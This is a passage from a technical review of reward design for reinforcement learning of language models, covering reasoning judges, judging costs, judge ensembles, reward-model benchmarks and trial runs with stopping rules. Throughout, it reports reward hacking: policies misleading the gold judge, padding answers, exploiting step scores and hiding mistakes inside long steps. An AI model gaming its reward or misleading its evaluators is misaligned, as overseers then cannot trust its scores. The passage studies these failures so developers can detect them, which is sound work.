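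In a second test, different judges labelled preference pairs for about 80,000 prompts, and a Qwen2.5-7B model was trained on each judge's labels with DPO. Its score on Arena-Hard rose from 18.3 to 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o, 53.8 with labels from the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 55.4 with labels from the 32-billion-parameter one. The confidence intervals extend two to three points either way and overlap, and the benchmark also uses a model as judge. One reason to expect less exploitation here is that the judges labelled existing responses, so the policy could not try new ones on them. The labelling took only one pass over the data.

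Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Think-RM* that policies trained with a long-reasoning judge outperformed those trained with a scalar reward model. They trained the judge to imitate the longest correct reasoning for each example. In one version, they also divided each verdict by the number of reasoning tokens before it, on the assumption that long deliberation indicates a close call. A preference reached after 500 tokens then counts twice as much as one reached after 1,000. The two groups of policies also differed in their training signal, since one trained on comparisons and the other on separate scores.

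*RationalRewards* (2026) reports a similar result in image generation. Scalar rewards rose while the images visibly deteriorated, whereas rewards from a model that first wrote out its reasons continued to track quality. The paper's explanation is that a score is harder to inflate when the judge must justify it for each aspect of the image. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this protection has limits, because their judges also reasoned before scoring.

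### The cost of judging

A reasoning judge can use as much computation as the policy it trains. Liu and colleagues ran policy training on 32 A100 GPUs and set aside another 32 for the reasoning judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge's share was roughly 3,800 GPU-hours. Training the judge beforehand took less, about 160 to 240 GPU-hours for distillation and another 640 to 1,280 for reinforcement learning, based on the times they report. These figures exclude the computation used to generate the gold judge's scores and reasoning.

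Comparing responses takes much more computation than scoring them separately. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, so comparing every pair took 28 judgements instead of eight, or 3.5 times as many. Training with comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware. Time probably grew more than the number of judgements in part because the judge has to read two responses for each comparison.

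The extra computation made the judge more accurate but did not change the outcome. The reasoning judge that compared pairs agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning version. Again, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking, and the one trained with the reasoning judge got high scores from the gold judge partly by misleading it.

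Several methods get relative judgements with less computation. Song and colleagues mention one that picks a response from the group as a reference and compares each of the others with it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) arranges the responses in a ring and compares each one only with its neighbours. The GRPO run in *Reward Reasoning Model* compared each response with four others chosen at random.

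| Method | Judgements for 8 responses | Judgements for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 16 |
| Comparison with one response from the group | 7 | 15 |
| Ring | 8 | 16 |
| Four random opponents each | 32 | 64 |
| Every pair | 28 | 120 |

Choosing opponents at random saves no computation in a group of eight, because it takes 32 matches and there are only 28 possible pairs. Some matches are repeats, so on average they cover only about 23 of those pairs. Random matching does save computation in larger groups, because the number of matches grows in proportion to the group's size, while the number of possible pairs grows roughly with its square.

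*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another option that uses little computation. Its judge compares each response with an anchor, a fixed response to the same prompt, and rates it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. The anchor takes the same position throughout a group, so a bias towards whichever response comes first affects every member equally. This worked better than scoring each response separately, which squeezed each group's scores into about a quarter of the reward range. At the other extreme, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, uses a reasoning judge with 235 billion parameters to compare every pair of responses, to get a high-quality training signal.

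Both of these recipes also needed a separate adjustment for length. Beam's developers subtract a penalty for long answers because their judge preferred long answers, and NVIDIA's give a bonus for concise answers of good quality. Evidently, such corrections can be necessary even with a powerful judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports a milder form of the problem. After training with a written judge, the policy wrapped short answers in full sentences, which added a median of 9 to 17 tokens and lowered its scores on tests that measure word overlap.

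### Larger judges, more calls and repeated verdicts

A larger judge doesn't reliably produce a better policy. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared judges with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and a proprietary model, Claude Sonnet, all using the same rubrics, and the resulting policies were of similar quality. The paper attributes this to the rubrics, which narrow the judge's task to applying stated criteria consistently. This is compatible with Wang's experiment, where larger judges helped, because the judges there were much smaller than QUBRIC's and had no criteria to apply.

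A judge may not need to write out its verdicts. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict whether a response meets a criterion. A policy trained with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with the larger model. Because much of the judging ran in parallel, the full training runs differed less, at 8.9 and 11.2 hours.

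The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also graded the final policies. The larger judge had no such training. Still, the result shows that a smaller judge trained for the task can beat a larger one that isn't. The probes are also another case in which accuracy did not predict results. As the underlying model grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe's F1 on fixed responses rose from 0.835 to 0.864, but the trained policy's score fell from 0.643 to 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same high score, which left GRPO with little to learn from.

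Asking a judge to write a critique before its verdict can even make the trained policy worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared three ways of using a judge across 16 combinations of policy, judge and test. Writing the critique first gave the best policy in only three combinations, while giving the verdict first and the critique afterwards was best in twelve. The reasoning in a critique can't improve a verdict already given, so it can't explain why putting the verdict first worked better. The wording of the request may matter, or a weak judge may do better without a mistaken critique to follow.

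The same study compared judging each rubric criterion in a separate call with judging all the criteria in one call. Separate calls trained the better policy in 10 of the 16 combinations. If the two methods were equally good and the results independent, separate calls would still win at least 10 times about 23% of the time. This is weak evidence for a method that needs 7 to 20 times as many calls on rubrics with 7 to 20 items.

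Extra judgements seem more useful for finding out which rewards to ignore than for averaging. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on medical questions with each of five judges, using identical rubrics. The trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. Training on the average of two judges' scores gave 0.307, between the results for those two judges alone, so doubling the number of judgements was worse than using only the better judge.

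Averaging the two judges' rewards became useful once the researchers neutralised the responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total. They gave each of these responses the average reward of the remaining responses in its group, which made its advantage zero. This raised the score to 0.347. Their best version used a different pair of judges, also gave more weight to the more confident judge, and reached 0.364. One of its judges, GPT-4o mini, also graded the test. On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, too small a difference to show that the ensemble helped there.

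*RAR^2* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated verdicts from one judge, gpt-oss-120b. A criterion is informative if its verdicts differ between responses by more than they vary when the judge rereads the same response. If a fraction $\phi$ of the variance in single verdicts comes from stable differences between responses, then after averaging $K$ verdicts that fraction becomes

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}$$

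The fraction reaches one half after four verdicts if $\phi = 0.2$, and after 19 if $\phi = 0.05$. The method estimates this fraction for each criterion and drops those that probably fall below one half, unless the evidence is too weak or developers have chosen to protect the criterion.

The comparison method used the same number of verdicts but averaged them all. Dropping the unreliable criteria raised the average score on five medical and professional test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter policy. These tests also use rubrics, so a consistent preference in the judge's verdicts could raise the scores without improving the answers. Filtering helped whether the judge used low, medium or high reasoning effort. Even at high effort, more than 40% of the criteria in the HealthBench training data were unstable, so longer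 reasoning did not make the verdicts repeatable.

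## Choosing a reward design and testing it before a full run

Developers need tests that can identify a bad reward with less compute than a full training run. Agreement with the gold judge did not predict which of Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges would fail. Several groups have measured how well tests run before full training predict the trained policy's performance.

### What benchmark scores predict

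In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) judged reward models by human votes on the policies trained with them. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired each model's top-scoring response with one from a random rank, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each model's pairs. They entered the nine resulting policies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

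The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, a gap at which the better policy wins about 56% of the time. Llama was rated 1178 without the extra training, so four of the nine reward models did not improve it. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

The best single predictor of these ratings was how often a reward model agreed with people about which of two responses was better, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. However, the study covered only nine policies, so the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many metrics to find this one. DPO also gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the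 reward than PPO does.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured exploitation directly. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law to the gold reward, giving a curve $f$, and to the proxy reward, giving a curve $g$. Their degree of over-optimisation compares the two:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

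Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the furthest point tested. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the proxy score matches the gold score throughout, and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 means the area between the curves is half the area under the gold curve. $\gamma$ explained over 70% of the variation in how well policies did after PPO with different reward models, with correct answers to maths problems as the gold standard.

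Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small benchmark that predicts it. They tried 16 benchmark designs on 14 reward models. The table shows five of these designs, with results for one of the two policies tested.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Test | Variation in $\gamma$ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by a person | 1, by an early GPT-4 | Correct one scores higher | 3% |
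| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | Correct one scores higher | 82% |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from random models | Correct one beats all nine | 94% |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | Every correct one beats every wrong one | 94% |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | Average over the nine pairs | 89% |

RewardBench uses the design in the first row for maths. People wrote much shorter solutions than the models did, so a reward model could pass by preferring short text. Using solutions from several models removed that shortcut.

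The designs that predicted $\gamma$ best were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained nearly 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues computed $\gamma$ from best-of-n, which depends only on the top-scoring response, whereas PPO learns from the scores of all its samples.

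*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows the same difference between best-of-n and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results.

In 17 PPO runs, the benchmark identified weak reward models but did not separate the better ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers produced much worse policies because they were built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

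### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Benchmarks usually measure which response a reward model scores higher, but not by how much. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that this gap determines how fast a policy learns. In the rice example, suppose a policy recommends the fridge or the counter with equal probability. One reward model scores those answers 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly. If $p$ is the probability of the fridge answer and $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores, the gradient that raises $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta$. Without a KL penalty, the policy therefore takes 80 times as long to learn from the first model.

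Multiplying the first model's scores by 80 would fix this case. It wouldn't help a model that gives very low scores to nonsense the policy never writes and nearly equal scores to everything it does write, because the model's overall range is already wide. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale and measure the variance of their scores on the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

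$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against five reward models and a sixth built to rank every pair correctly but with little variance in its scores. That variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and the true reward rose more slowly with the sixth model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy. It was negative for accuracy alone, but the sixth model may account for much of that.

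For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall. Variance therefore predicts how quickly training raises reward, but not whether over-optimisation will follow. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not in the true reward.

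GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which corrects for a narrow scale but can't recover differences between responses that the scores don't reflect. Xie and colleagues saved eight groups of responses from late in training, and their 8-billion-parameter probe gave nearly constant scores within every group. This may explain why training with it produced a worse policy than training with the smaller probe.

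Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues found that different policies did best with different reward models, so a single leaderboard can't show which reward model is best for every policy. A developer can measure the variance without training by sampling a few hundred groups of responses from the policy and scoring them with the reward model.

### Benchmarks from 2026

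*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for judges that write out their reasons. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better response and its reasoning covers the decisive points in a reference explanation. In one example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly picks the comforting reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing empathy.

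The 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* picked the better response 74.7% of the time on one of the benchmark's three datasets, but 59% of its correct choices were based on the wrong reasons. Qwen3-14B was about as accurate, at 74.1%, and 40% of its correct choices were based on the wrong reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each judge, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with the 32-billion-parameter judge.

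The stricter score correlated with the results of trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. That difference depends heavily on the collapsed run. Across the six other policies, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy. Checking a judge's reasons looks worthwhile, but seven policies are too few to show how much it adds.

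Other new benchmarks predict training results less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings correlated only weakly with rankings after PPO (0.37), though better than those of two earlier benchmarks (0.14 or less). *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy predicts better when it accounts for whether an error would harm training, but concludes that reliably evaluating reward models remains an open problem. A benchmark can therefore rule out poor reward models, but choosing among the rest requires knowing the task and running a trial.

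### Questions that narrow the choice

If a program can check most of what matters about an outcome, using an answer key, a test suite or a formal proof checker, that check should be the main reward. Learned scores can then cover what the check misses instead of determining which answers are right.

Sampling 16 responses to each prompt before training shows how often the policy succeeds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the share of problems a model solved at least once in several attempts predicted its results after reinforcement learning. If most prompts produce both successes and failures, a pass/fail reward is enough to start with. If nearly all responses fail, the policy needs easier tasks, more samples or partial credit. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives partial credit for the requirements a program meets, but gives zero if the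 change breaks anything that worked before, so the policy can't make up for broken features by adding new ones.

Sentence-level rewards depend on judges being able to locate the faults in an answer. To test this, two people can independently mark the faulty sentences in the same hundred answers. If they mostly agree, sentence-level rewards are worth trying. If they agree only on which answer is better, a reward for each sentence would add noise, and the score should cover the whole response.

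A process reward model needs well-defined steps that it can judge separately, such as lines of algebra or tool calls with their results. For prose, scoring sentences or segments works better. Step scores are a poor fit for long reasoning with many abandoned attempts, even in mathematics.

The number of judgements in a run is the product of training steps, prompts per step, responses per prompt, units judged per response and votes per unit. A run of 1,000 steps with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt needs 256,000 judgements if each response is judged once as a whole. At 1,000 tokens per judgement, that is 256 million tokens. Judging ten sentences per response in separate calls raises the total to about 2.6 billion, and taking eight votes on each sentence raises it to about 20 billion. Asking for all ten verdicts in one call avoids most of the tenfold increase from judging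 sentences separately.

### Competition mathematics

The reward for competition mathematics should be a check of the final answer, used with GRPO. If the policy gets 5% of its attempts right on a typical problem, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no correct answer. The simplest way to reduce this share is to start with easier problems. If all-wrong groups remain common, a process reward model can score the steps in only those groups, as in *VeriGate*.

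If the answer check fails, it will probably be by accepting right answers with bad reasoning, such as a pattern guessed from a few small cases. Wang and colleagues warn of this problem. Accuracy doesn't measure it, so someone has to read a sample of solutions with correct answers at each checkpoint, record the share that contain a wrong step, and treat a rise in that share as a warning sign.

The policy may also exploit the step scores. One sign is that the process reward rises in groups where every answer is wrong, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer stays flat. Another is a sudden change in the number of steps. Either is a reason to remove the step scores and go back to using the answer check alone.

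### Long factual answers

No simple rule can grade a two-page answer about a drug's side effects, but a judge with access to reliable sources can check its claims one at a time, which makes errors easy to locate. One false claim shouldn't lower the reward for the true claims around it. The reward should therefore be a factuality score for each sentence, plus a score for how completely the whole answer covers the question.

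The size of the penalty needs care. If a true claim earns 1 and a false one loses $c$, adding a claim that is true with probability $p$ pays off on average when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a true claim earns 1 and a false claim loses 1, the policy gains by adding any claim that is more than 50% likely to be true. A penalty of 4 raises that threshold to 80%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. If true claims earn nothing, every uncertain claim lowers the expected reward, so the policy does best by making no claims. The completeness score is meant to prevent this.

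The policy is likely to pad answers with safe facts if the penalty is low, and to give short or evasive answers if it is high. Counting the claims in each answer helps detect both problems, especially alongside a check of how many facts the answer covers from a list that a good answer must contain. If the number of claims rises but coverage of the list doesn't, the policy is padding. If the share of true claims rises while coverage falls, it is leaving out facts the user needs.

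A third possibility is that answers start to look well researched without being more accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model on legal questions with GRPO lowered its accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A citation should therefore earn a reward only if the judge has opened the source and found the claim there.

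### Open-ended writing

Short stories have no answer key or natural steps, and readers who agree that a story is dull may disagree about which sentence made it dull, so it is better to give one score for the whole story. A reasoning judge can give that score using criteria written for the particular prompt. If the budget allows, it can compare each story with a fixed reference story, which makes small differences easier to judge. Stories should get the same reward if their scores differ by less than the judge's scores vary when it rates the same story repeatedly. Otherwise, training makes the judge's accidental preferences part of the model's usual style.

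The likely failure is that every story drifts towards whatever the judge scores highly, as with the stories that nearly all came to include the word "galactic". Reward models can acquire such biases by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A phrase, opening or plot device that becomes more common across unrelated prompts is a sign of this drift. Counting repeated phrases often catches it before a second judge does, since that judge may share the bias. Penalties for specific patterns can then delay the problem, but blind comparisons by human readers should decide whether the writing has improved.

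### A trial run

The test that needs the least compute involves no training. A developer samples 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, uses each candidate reward to pick the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and has an independent judge score the picks. If a reward's picks start getting worse by 64 samples, or about 3 nats of KL divergence, it isn't worth training on. A reward that passes can still fail in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well with best-of-n, but policies trained on two of them with PPO soon deteriorated.

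Developers who have already trained policies on several rewards can use the method in *PoEM* (2026), which combines those policies' probabilities to predict the policy that a new reward would produce. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy's log-probability rises linearly with the reward, so if the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, a similar weighted sum of the old policies' log-probabilities gives the new policy. The method is useful for screening rewards, but it probably can't predict a habit that none of the existing policies has learned.

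The next stage is a short reinforcement learning run with a small policy, preferably from the same model family as the full-sized one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* used a 1-billion-parameter policy, 20,000 training samples and 500 held-out prompts. To tell whether a finer reward helps, the trial should include a baseline policy trained with one score per response, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps.

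The judge that scores the held-out responses must not supply rewards or training labels, and should come from a different model family than the training judge. If an answer key exists, it is better than a judge. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a five-point drop is probably real, but a two-point drop could be chance. Detecting a two-point drop takes about 2,500 prompts.

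Checks should be frequent at the start of a run. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested policies every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. That interval would have been too long for the model in *Better Call Reward*, which dropped from 42 to 28 correct answers out of 84 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. The training reward rose over the same period, and the KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, so a KL limit would not have stopped the run.

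Developers should set the stopping rules before the trial begins. A reasonable rule is to stop when the independent score is more than two standard errors below its best value at two consecutive checks, and to keep the best checkpoint. The peak implied by the scaling laws can suggest where to check more often, but it doesn't carry over between algorithms. The training reward is no guide to when to stop. Across the runs in *CircuitLens* (2026), which trained models on different selections of maths problems, the training reward had a correlation of −0.18 with later accuracy.

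At every check, the log should also record these quantities, separately for each type of prompt:

- Response length. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that a more robust reward model led to responses 40% shorter and a win rate 7% higher, so some of the length that training adds can be worthless. Longer reasoning can also be a real improvement, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so length means little without the independent score beside it.
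- Step count. A fall to one step suggests that the policy is hiding mistakes inside a long step, and a sharp rise suggests filler.
- Refusals and empty answers. These avoid most penalties, and an average score can hide them if they occur on only one type of prompt.
- The share of groups with nearly identical scores, which teach the policy little.

It also helps to read the twenty highest-scoring responses at each check, because exploitation tends to appear there first. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* notes that comparing average scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Rewording the twenty responses and scoring them again shows how much of the reward depends on style.

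### What a trial can miss

In *Stop Summation*, the policy trained on step scores alone improved for 270 steps before it began to exploit them, so a 200-step trial would have missed the problem. A larger policy may also find exploits that a small one can't produce, such as arguments persuasive enough to mislead the judge. The spread of scores depends on the policy too, so a reward that works quickly for training a small model may barely distinguish between a large model's answers.

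Conversely, a small policy may fail at nearly every task and make a sound reward look useless. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models, for example, might have suggested that outcome rewards don't work.

Rare failures are easy to overlook. If one response in a thousand contains dangerous advice, a check of 500 responses has only a 39% chance of including at least one. An independent judge can also share the training judge's mistakes. The full run therefore needs the same log and stopping rules as the trial, and people should keep reading samples throughout.
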